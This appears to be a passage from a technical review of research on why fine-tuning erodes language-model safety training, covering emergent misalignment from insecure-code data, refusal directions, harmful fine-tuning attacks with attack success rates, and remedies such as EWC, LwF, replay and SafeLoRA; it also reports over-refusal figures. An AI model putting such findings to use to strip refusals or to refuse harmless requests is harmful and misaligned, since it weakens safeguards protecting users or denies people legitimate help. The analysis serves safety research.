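A second argument for reversion comes from models trained to write code with security flaws, the standard example of emergent misalignment. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that these models return to how they were before alignment rather than learning new bad behavior. The study compares three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the aligned model, and the aligned model after fine-tuning on insecure code.

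For each layer, Giordani calculated the average difference between the aligned and base models' activations, called it the alignment direction, and measured how far each model lay along it. The insecure-code model stayed close to the aligned model in the early layers but drifted toward the base model from around layer 30. Like the reversion direction, this measurement has a sign, so the result is evidence that the model moved back toward the base model. But the measurement ignores movement in every other direction, so a model that had also moved much further in other directions could give the same result.

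Giordani also measured the probability each model assigned to a set of existing answers and the uncertainty in its next-token predictions. In the table, a log probability closer to zero means the model assigned the answers a higher probability, and higher entropy means more uncertainty.

| Answers | Log probability: base | Aligned | Insecure code | Entropy: base | Aligned | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
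| General instructions (Alpaca) | −95.3 | −123.9 | −81.9 | 1.98 | 1.11 | 1.38 |
| Factual questions (TruthfulQA) | −43.1 | −77.5 | −33.9 | 2.19 | 1.14 | 1.40 |
| Toxic answers | −171.2 | −235.3 | −164.7 | 1.48 | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| Insecure code | −49.7 | −105.4 | −18.3 | 1.14 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

On eight of the nine datasets that Giordani tested, the insecure-code model assigned the answers an even higher probability than the base model did. Its uncertainty stayed closer to the aligned model's than to the base model's on all nine. A full return to the earlier state would bring both measures close to the base model's values, so this looks more like a partial loosening of post-training.

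The change also wasn't specific to safety. The aligned model assigned lower probability than the base model to harmless answers as well as harmful ones, probably because it had learned a narrow style. Fine-tuning raised the probability of both. The drift toward the base model's activations also had a similar shape on harmless code and factual questions. Giordani attributes this to alignment affecting how the model processes every input. But the result fits at least as well with fine-tuning weakening everything the model had learned in post-training, including safety.

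A further experiment compared the gradients from insecure code with those from an "educational" version of the data. The educational version had the same answers, but the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as testing a security scanner. Gradients from the two datasets were often perpendicular or pointed in opposite directions, which Giordani interprets as a sign that training can actively reverse alignment.

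The gradients point in opposite directions partly because Giordani subtracted their average before comparing them. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exact opposites. Subtracting the overall average has the same effect on the average gradients of any two groups of equal size. The experiment therefore shows that the model's gradients depend on the user's purpose, but not that one dataset pushes against alignment. Giordani calls the gradient evidence suggestive and says that differences in the structure of the data could explain it.

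The educational data would also make a good control because training on it doesn't cause broad misalignment, according to the earlier work that Giordani builds on. If a model trained on it drifted as far toward the base model as the misaligned model did, that drift couldn't be enough to cause the misalignment.

### Refusal directions during harmful fine-tuning

Asif and Amiri followed the structure behind refusal while it broke down. Refusal can survive the removal of its main direction, so it makes sense to track several. They identified a small group of directions in the aligned model's activations that control refusal, which they call a refusal cone. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples, once with LoRA and once with a method that trains small edits to the activations, and measured four things as training went on:

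- how much of the activation for a harmful request lay within the original refusal directions, as a share of its length
- how large that part of the activation was
- how far the refusal directions had rotated, when calculated afresh from the fine-tuned model
- how much of each update's effect on the activations fell within the original refusal directions

All four measurements changed steadily with both methods and closely followed the rise in the attack success rate. After LoRA training, the model answered between 69% and 75% of harmful requests, depending on the benchmark. Asif and Amiri conclude that fine-tuning displaces the structure behind refusal, and they argue from this that generic forgetting is not a full explanation.

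The measurements are good evidence that the updates changed the refusal structure, but they don't test direction well. The last of the four, for instance, is a ratio of lengths, so an update that strengthened refusal would score as high as one that weakened it. The measure of rotation has a stranger property. With a single refusal direction $b_0$ and its fine-tuned counterpart $b_t$, both of length 1, it reduces to

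$$\text{drift}=1-|b_0\cdot b_t|$$

A rotation of 60 degrees gives a drift of 0.5, and one of 90 degrees gives 1. But a complete flip in direction gives a drift of 0, the same as no change. The second measurement gives more information about direction, but any cause of lost refusals could weaken the refusal signal.

The main analysis also has no control direction or random baseline. A random change in 4,096 dimensions would have only about 3% of its length along four given directions, so even a small measured share could be far above chance. But fine-tuning might have disturbed directions that control tone or answer length just as much. Without a comparison to directions like these, the results can't show that the damage went beyond generic forgetting.

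Any theory would predict that harmful training data changes the refusal directions. To protect refusal, Asif and Amiri added a penalty for changing these directions, and the attack success rate stayed at 2% or less. This suggests that ten harmful examples have to change these directions to weaken refusal. It doesn't follow that benign data cause the same kind of change. The protected Llama model also scored 67% on GSM8K, compared with 76% for the LoRA model. The two methods differ in other ways, but the gap may mean that other skills also depend on the refusal directions.

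### Whether safety has directions of its own

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) ran the study with the best controls, *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, and reached a largely negative conclusion. For each of five Llama and Qwen models, they calculated how alignment had changed the base model's weights and ranked the directions of that change from largest to smallest. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either 20,000 math problems or 4,000 harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay along the top-ranked directions.

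Harmful updates did not concentrate in the leading directions, although they should have if safety had its own directions. For both math and harmful data, the share of an update along the leading directions grew in proportion to how many the researchers included. Randomly chosen directions gave the same result.

The leading directions did affect behavior more. The table, calculated from the published scores, shows how much of the effect of fine-tuning remained when the researchers kept only the leading half of the directions or only a random half. The harmfulness figures come from models trained on harmful answers, and the accuracy figures from models trained on math.

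| Model | Added harmfulness: leading half | Random half | Added math accuracy: leading half | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 69% | 43% | 57% | 43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 56% | 45% | 52% | 43% |
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 21% | 60% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49% | 22% | 36% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44% | 28% | 29% | 0% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are directions of general learning, which strengthen useful and harmful behavior alike. The leading half beat the random half in every comparison in the table, which supports this conclusion. But the advantage was larger for harmfulness than for math in four of the five models, so the directions may still be somewhat specific to safety. The math figures are rough, though, because the paper rounds accuracy to the nearest percentage point.

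In a more realistic test, they mixed harmful answers into the math data and then removed the part of the update along the leading directions. Harmfulness and math accuracy fell together. Removing these directions lowered accuracy more than removing random ones did, but lowered harmfulness at a similar rate.

They also compared the main directions of different updates. In the aligned models, the math update overlapped more with the harmful update than the alignment update did. In models given only safety training on top of the base model, the greatest overlap was between the math and safety updates. So benign fine-tuning affects the same directions as safety training, which is all that ordinary forgetting requires.

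These measurements don't test whether fine-tuning moves a model backward. The overlap measure is the same for an update and its exact opposite, so reversing the alignment change, as the researchers did for some comparisons, doesn't affect the result. The concentration test could also miss a real reversal. A long enough update with a cosine of −0.1 to the safety change can undo that change, even though only 1% of the update's squared length lies along it. A share that small would be almost undetectable in a test that covers a quarter or half of all directions.

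The results from Ponkshe and colleagues are compatible with the finding by Jain and colleagues that safety training acts mainly on unsafe inputs, although the two seem to conflict. Ponkshe and colleagues sorted updates by the output directions they write to, whereas Jain and colleagues also examined which inputs trigger them. A change can write to directions that many skills share and still take effect only on harmful requests.

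Harmful and harmless prompts can activate the same directions and still be separable. Suppose harmless prompts all lie near +1 on a line and harmful prompts near −1. Both groups use the same single direction, but their positions along it separate them perfectly. Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts activate overlapping sets of directions, and they take this as evidence against a separate region for safety. This overlap is not evidence against a refusal direction, however, because a refusal direction depends on the difference between the two groups' average positions.

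Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning disturbs some alignment-related concepts more than others. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) tracked directions for several such concepts, calculated much like the refusal direction. After supervised fine-tuning, the directions for stereotypes and coordination stayed fairly stable while others shifted. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers largely preserved the model's alignment.

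The stable concepts serve as control directions, which most of these studies lack. Their stability makes uniform random damage unlikely. But a model may learn about stereotypes mainly in pretraining, which would make stereotypes an unfair control. The paper also reports a strong correlation between shifts in the concept directions and changes in behavior. This supports using the directions as measurements, but the correlation would appear whether fine-tuning had reversed the earlier training or changed the model in an unrelated direction.

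### Losing refusal without moving backward

Even a fair measurement of backward movement wouldn't show that it caused the loss of refusal. Guo and colleagues asked whether benign fine-tuning damages safety through examples whose gradients conflict with it. Such conflict made the loss of safety more severe, but general drift from benign fine-tuning was enough to disrupt refusal substantially without it.

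This is one of the more direct results suggesting that opposition isn't the complete explanation, because it compares benign data with other benign data. It doesn't rule out reversion, since a model could drift back toward its base regardless of the gradients of individual examples. Conflict did increase the damage, so opposition probably contributes to the loss when the data produce such conflict.

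In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues defined an alignment direction as the difference in weights between an aligned and an unaligned model. They found that moving the weights perpendicular to this direction quickly compromised safety. Refusal can therefore fail without any reversal along the alignment direction.

How far this result applies to real fine-tuning depends on how far the weights move. The random noise that destroyed refusal for Kim and colleagues was nearly perpendicular too, but probably far larger than a fine-tuning update. A direct comparison would split a real benign update into the part that reverses safety training and the remainder, then apply each separately to the aligned model. If the remainder removed most refusals, reversal would be unnecessary. If the reversing part removed them while the remainder carried the new skill, reversal would be a good explanation. The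 comparison would also need to include both parts at equal length, to rule out an effect of size alone.

### The loss landscape after fine-tuning

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* looks at how the loss on harmful content changes as a model's weights change. Fine-tuned models kept the geometry of this loss landscape under every fine-tuning method tested. The paper suggests that fine-tuning shifts safety behavior to less influential parts of the weights rather than erasing it.

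A loss landscape covers every possible setting of the weights, so fine-tuning moves the model to another place on the landscape for a fixed set of harmful examples but doesn't change the landscape itself. The finding means that the landscape near the fine-tuned model resembles the landscape near the aligned one, which makes widespread destruction unlikely. But safety training itself changes the weights only slightly, so the landscape near the model before safety training might look much the same. In that case, a model could lose all of its safety training and still produce the same result.

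The result also seems to conflict with the sharp rise in safety curvature that Guo and colleagues measured after benign fine-tuning. The two may be compatible, because the curvature was measured for refusals, whereas the preserved geometry concerns harmful content. A model can become much less certain about refusing while the relative difficulty of different harmful answers stays the same.

The repair method that the paper builds on this finding gives more evidence about the cause. It raises the training loss on harmful answers while protecting performance on the new task. It made fine-tuned models safer without fully restoring their earlier weights, and they kept the new skill and sometimes improved at it. As in the blocking experiment by Poppi and Lukas, a model could be both safe and good at the new task, so learning the task can't by itself require losing refusal, which makes that loss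 look like a side effect. But the repair trains directly against harmful answers, so, as with fast relearning, showing that any of the original safety training survived requires a control model without safety training.

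## What remedies for forgetting reveal about the cause

Researchers were working on ways to prevent catastrophic forgetting long before they noticed that fine-tuning weakens refusals, and several groups have now applied these methods to safety. If one of these methods also keeps a model safe, that may suggest that forgetting made the model unsafe, but it does not prove it.

If a method designed to prevent forgetting preserves safety training, that shows forgetting was the cause only if the method would have failed against a different cause, and many would not. Freezing every weight, for example, would work equally well whether the cause was forgetting, fine-tuning data that opposes the safety training, or reversion toward the base model. What a method's success reveals about the cause therefore depends on what the method holds in place and whether it uses examples of refusal to do so.

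### How the methods work

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) makes some weights harder to change than others. Before fine-tuning, the developer runs safety examples through the aligned model and measures how strongly the probability of the right answer depends on each weight. The average square of that slope is the weight's importance, $F_i$. Fine-tuning then minimizes

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{safe}})^2$$

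where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new data, $\theta^{\text{safe}}$ is the aligned model's weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) explains that, near a minimum, this importance matches the curvature of the old loss. The EWC penalty is therefore close to the standard estimate of forgetting, except that it ignores interactions between weights. Both give the same value for a change to the weights and for the exact opposite change, so EWC resists a reversal of safety training no more than an equal change in the other direction.

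Learning without Forgetting (LwF) constrains activations instead of weights. In the version that Alssum and colleagues used, each new example goes through both the model in training and a frozen copy of the aligned model. Training penalizes any difference between their last hidden states $h$, the activations from which a model computes its next-token scores:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new data}}\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_{\text{safe}}(x)\rVert^2$$

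With benign data, LwF never trains the model on a harmful request or a refusal.

Dark Experience Replay (DER) does use safety examples. The developer stores some harmful requests and refusals, along with the logits $z$ that the aligned model produced for them. Fine-tuning mixes these examples into the new data and penalizes any change in the logits $f_\theta(x)$:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim\text{stored}}\lVert f_\theta(x)-z\rVert^2$$

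The logits carry more information than the text of a refusal, because they also record how likely every alternative was.

### Benign and poisoned data

Alssum and colleagues gave the base Llama-2-7B model safety training on 10,000 examples. Half were harmful requests with refusals, and half were harmless requests that sound harmful, with ordinary answers. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on math problems, film-review sentences or programming tasks, and averaged the attack success rate over three benchmarks. After ordinary fine-tuning on film reviews, the rate was only 6.2%, so there was little loss of safety to prevent. The table shows most of the methods they tried on the other two tasks.

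| Method | Safety examples used during fine-tuning | Attack success after math | Math accuracy | Attack success after programming | Programming score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No | 66.0% | 24.8 | 46.4% | 20.7 |
| EWC | No | 44.8% | 23.8 | 8.7% | 8.5 |
| LwF | No | 2.7% | 20.4 | 4.3% | 18.9 |
| MagMax (merging weights afterward) | No | 16.0% | 22.8 | 9.3% | 14.6 |
| A-GEM | Yes | 0.9% | 22.6 | 0.4% | 20.7 |
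| DER | Yes | 0.5% | 22.0 | 0.5% | 18.9 |

EWC did poorly, even though its importance weights measured what mattered for safety. After fine-tuning on math, the model had learned nearly as much as with ordinary fine-tuning but still answered 45% of harmful requests. After fine-tuning on programming, it was much safer, but its programming score was less than half as high as with ordinary fine-tuning, so EWC may have protected safety largely by blocking learning. EWC also measures importance using squared gradients, which shrink as a model becomes more certain of refusing, so it could have treated the weights behind a well-learned refusal as unimportant.

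LwF supports the forgetting explanation better, because it kept the model safe on benign data that contained no refusals. But it also lowered math accuracy by 4.4 points, and in a test on Mistral-7B, accuracy was 36.6 with LwF and 49.8 without it. If math examples do train the model against refusing, a method that makes the model learn less from them will also weaken that effect. A useful comparison would be to stop ordinary fine-tuning early, at the accuracy LwF reached, and measure safety there.

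A-GEM (averaged gradient episodic memory) appears to test directly whether updates from the new data oppose safety training. At each step, it compares the update from the new data with the update that would improve performance on stored safety examples, and removes any part of the first that conflicts with the second. This nearly eliminated the loss of safety from fine-tuning on benign data, with little loss of performance on the new tasks.

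But A-GEM checks updates against the model's current safety loss, not against the path that safety training took. If safety training ended at the bottom of a valley in that loss, A-GEM blocks any further climb once the weights drift up either side. It would do so whether they were drifting back toward the base model or away from it, so ordinary forgetting would give the same result.

In a second set of runs, 10% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful requests with harmful answers. Alssum and colleagues expect conflict as well as forgetting in this setting. Ordinary fine-tuning produced attack success rates of 77% to 87% across the three tasks. The rates were 1.7% to 5.9% with DER and 6.8% to 16.6% with A-GEM.

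The LwF results on poisoned data are harder to trust. All three attack success rates match those on benign data to a tenth of a point, which is very unlikely for separately trained models, so there may be a copying error. With 20% harmful examples, LwF's rate on math jumped to 55.6%, while DER's was 3.5%. It makes sense that LwF would fail once there are enough harmful answers to outweigh its penalty, because the two require different next-token scores from the same activations.

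DER worked about as well when the fine-tuning data openly opposed the safety training as when the data was benign. Its success on benign data therefore doesn't show that forgetting caused the loss of safety training there.

### Teaching refusal again or keeping the old outputs

Replay can preserve a model's safety by retraining it to refuse or by keeping its old outputs from changing. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, distinguished between these two effects. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three tasks in sequence: completing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, plus the same 500 stored safety examples. The safety examples consisted of 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests, written to look suspicious, with helpful answers.

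One version trained the model on the stored answers. Another trained it only to match the starting model's logits, as DER does. A third did both. The table shows averages over three task orders, with over-refusal measured on a deliberately difficult set of harmless requests.

| Training | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: attack success | Llama: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
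| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| New tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| With stored answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| With old outputs | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| With both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Training Mistral on the stored answers cut attack success by 51.1 points from its starting level and raised over-refusal by 53.4 points. Matching the old outputs changed them by only 5.4 and 5.1 points. The same contrast is harder to see on Llama because it already refused most harmful requests and most of the difficult harmless ones. On an easier set of harmless requests, Llama's over-refusal rose from 4.8% to 24.9% with the stored answers but was 4.5% with the old outputs.

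If replaying refusals only prevented forgetting, Mistral should have ended near the 52% it started at, not at 1%. The repair with a single refusal also left Mistral safer than it began. Training on stored refusals is further safety training, so it would make a model safer regardless of what the other data had done. It also has the side effects of more safety training. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) also found that adding too many safety examples can make a model reject harmless queries.

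Training a model to match its old outputs is much closer to pure prevention, and it preserved the starting models' faults as well as their strengths. As in the blocking experiment by Poppi and Lukas, performance on the new tasks barely dropped, which is evidence against the idea that the fine-tuning data opposes safety training. But the method still trains on harmful requests, and keeping the outputs on those requests fixed would resist change whatever its cause.

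In the runs without replay, Llama's over-refusal fell by 61 points while its attack success rose by 33 points. The model became more willing to answer in general, which is some evidence for targeted reversal. Ordinary forgetting could also produce this pattern if harmless requests that look suspicious are closer to the refusal boundary than harmful ones and cross it first.

Task order also mattered a lot. Across the six orders, Llama's final attack success rate without replay ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%, and Mistral's from 57.9% to 76.2%. Both models ended up least safe when science questions came last. Llama's rate rose only to 10.4% when it trained on science first, but averaged 47.7% after the two orders that ended with science.

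Every order used the same 15,000 examples, so a steady drift toward the base model can't explain a range this wide. Attack success sometimes fell during the last task. In one order, Mistral's rate dropped from 72.9% to 57.9% during the final training on code, which included no safety examples. Some refusals may have become accessible again, as the hidden facts did in the biography experiments, or the model may have started answering harmful requests with something useless, such as code.

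Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tracked the refusal direction in each model. On Mistral, training the model to match its old outputs kept the direction almost unchanged, with a cosine of 0.976 to the original. Training on stored answers lowered the cosine to 0.718, yet produced a much safer model. Ordinary fine-tuning rotated the direction about as much, to a cosine of 0.737, and made the model less safe than it was at the start. The model trained with both output matching and stored answers had a cosine of 0.960, close to that of output matching alone, but answered 7.1% of harmful requests, compared with 46.7% for output matching alone.

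A preserved refusal direction is a sign that the model hasn't changed much, which is reassuring only if the model was safe to begin with. On Llama, deleting the model's own refusal direction removed 71% of refusals after training on old outputs but only 6% after training on stored answers. Refusals in the model trained on stored answers must therefore depend mostly on something else, perhaps a direction in another layer. This makes a rotated refusal direction poor evidence of damage and even weaker evidence of reversal.

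### Methods without safety examples

Methods that never train on refusals are more informative, because they can't restore safety by teaching it again. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* compares several of them on aligned models fine-tuned on general instructions, math, medical questions and reading comprehension in turn. One penalizes KL divergence from the aligned model. Another, O-LoRA, trains the model on each task in directions perpendicular to those used for earlier tasks. The attack success rates below are averages over the four stages.

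| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Training on mid-sized gradients only | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

EWC clearly helped only one model, and on a second benchmark it left Llama slightly less safe than ordinary fine-tuning did (31.0% against 27.8%). The KL penalty hardly helped. A remedy's failure is evidence against forgetting as the cause only if the remedy did prevent the model from forgetting something else.

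With ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen2.5's math accuracy fell from 67.1% to 55.3% during the medical training. With the KL penalty, it rose to 70.8%, so the penalty fully protected math but barely protected safety. O-LoRA had the opposite effect on the same model. Math accuracy ended at 40.4%, compared with 64.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, but attacks succeeded less than half as often.

I think this is the best evidence from any of the remedies that the loss of refusal isn't just part of a general drift. But it comes from only one model, and the attack success rates varied widely between stages. Ordinary forgetting could also produce the pattern if math and refusal depend on different weights. On Llama and Qwen3, the KL penalty did little for math either, so we can't infer anything about the cause from its failure to protect safety there.

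The contrast with LwF is also hard to interpret. Both methods keep a model close to its aligned version on the new data, yet one nearly eliminated the loss of safety and the other did almost nothing. The experiments differed in their models, tasks and probably the strength of the penalty, and any of these might explain the different results. Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that two well-known safety methods, SafeLoRA and SaLoRA, are similarly hard to compare because their developers used different training settings, harmful questions and judges.

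*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compared more methods on one model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was trained on medicine, law and code in turn. Ordinary fine-tuning cut the model's safety score, an average of its scores for refusal, truthfulness and lack of bias, from 91.4 to 43.6. EWC recovered 18% of that loss, O-LoRA 11%, and mixing in safety examples 44%. The paper's own method recovered 87%. It removes the part of each update that lies along directions important for safety, and also trains on safety prompts.

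General remedies for forgetting did worse than remedies aimed at safety, but this does not show that forgetting is the wrong diagnosis, because a method aimed at safety should do better whatever the cause is. Guo, Wu and Yiu recalculated EWC's importance weights for each domain, so the penalty may have protected medicine and law more than refusal. O-LoRA was not set up to protect safety either, since it only separates the new tasks from each other.

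Freezing weights is a more drastic version of EWC. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) froze the weights that mattered most for safety in Llama-2-7B-Chat and fine-tuned the rest on Alpaca examples. With 48% of the weights frozen, fine-tuning on 100 examples still produced an attack success rate of 94%, the same as with none frozen. Freezing lowered the rate substantially only when fine-tuning used ten examples.

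Fine-tuning can't change frozen weights, so the model must have lost its refusals through changes to the other weights. This fits loss of access well, since those weights may have overridden the refusal mechanism or stopped triggering it. It doesn't completely rule out reversal, because safety training may also have changed many of the unfrozen weights, and fine-tuning could have undone those changes.

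SafeLoRA compares the aligned model's weights with the base model's and, where a fine-tuning update doesn't resemble the difference, projects the update onto the directions of that difference. If fine-tuning removed safety by directly reversing the change that safety training made, this projection should keep the damaging part of the update and discard the rest. In tests by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, SafeLoRA instead cut the attack success rate on Llama from 38.3% to 20.3%, which suggests that much of the damage lay in other directions.

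But SafeLoRA may work partly by simply shrinking the fine-tuning update. It multiplies the update by $VV^\top/\lVert V\rVert$, where $V$ is the difference between the aligned and base weights. If $V$ has a single direction and a length of 0.1, this keeps only a tenth of the update even along that direction. On Mistral, the usual threshold didn't help, but projecting every update reduced attack success from 77.5% to 50.4%, almost exactly its rate before fine-tuning. Removing nearly all of the fine-tuning would have the same effect, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado didn't measure whether the projected models could still do the new tasks.

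### Making safety training more durable

A developer can also change the safety training itself. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that models learn a stock refusal much as they learn an arbitrary fixed sentence. They replaced stock refusals with answers that explain what is wrong with each request, and the resulting models were safer after benign fine-tuning in all three main comparisons. But much of that advantage existed before the fine-tuning. For Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning raised the share of harmful answers from 49% to 75% with stock refusals and from 29% to 59% with explanations, so the explanations didn't slow the loss of safety in that case.

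The method that Sabbaghi and colleagues developed applies to any skill that reinforcement learning can reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes a model's average reward. Theirs maximizes the lowest average reward among all models within a certain KL divergence of the current one, which works out to maximizing

$$-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{-r/\lambda}\right]$$

where $r$ is the reward for an answer and a smaller $\lambda$ means more caution. With $\lambda=1$, a model that always earns a reward of 1 scores 1. A model that earns 2 half the time and 0 the other half has the same average but scores only 0.57. Training therefore favors models that rarely give bad answers over those that are merely good on average.

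Safety training designed to withstand small changes to a model's weights preserved safety better than standard training through several kinds of later fine-tuning, even when that fine-tuning included no safety examples. This result doesn't identify the cause, because those small changes include ones that move the model back toward the base model, so the method could protect against either forgetting or targeted reversal. But when Sabbaghi and colleagues used the same method to teach math and then fine-tuned on code, accuracy on hard math problems was 22% higher than with standard training. The method isn't specific to refusal, so at least part of what makes refusal fragile is probably common to other skills learned in post-training.
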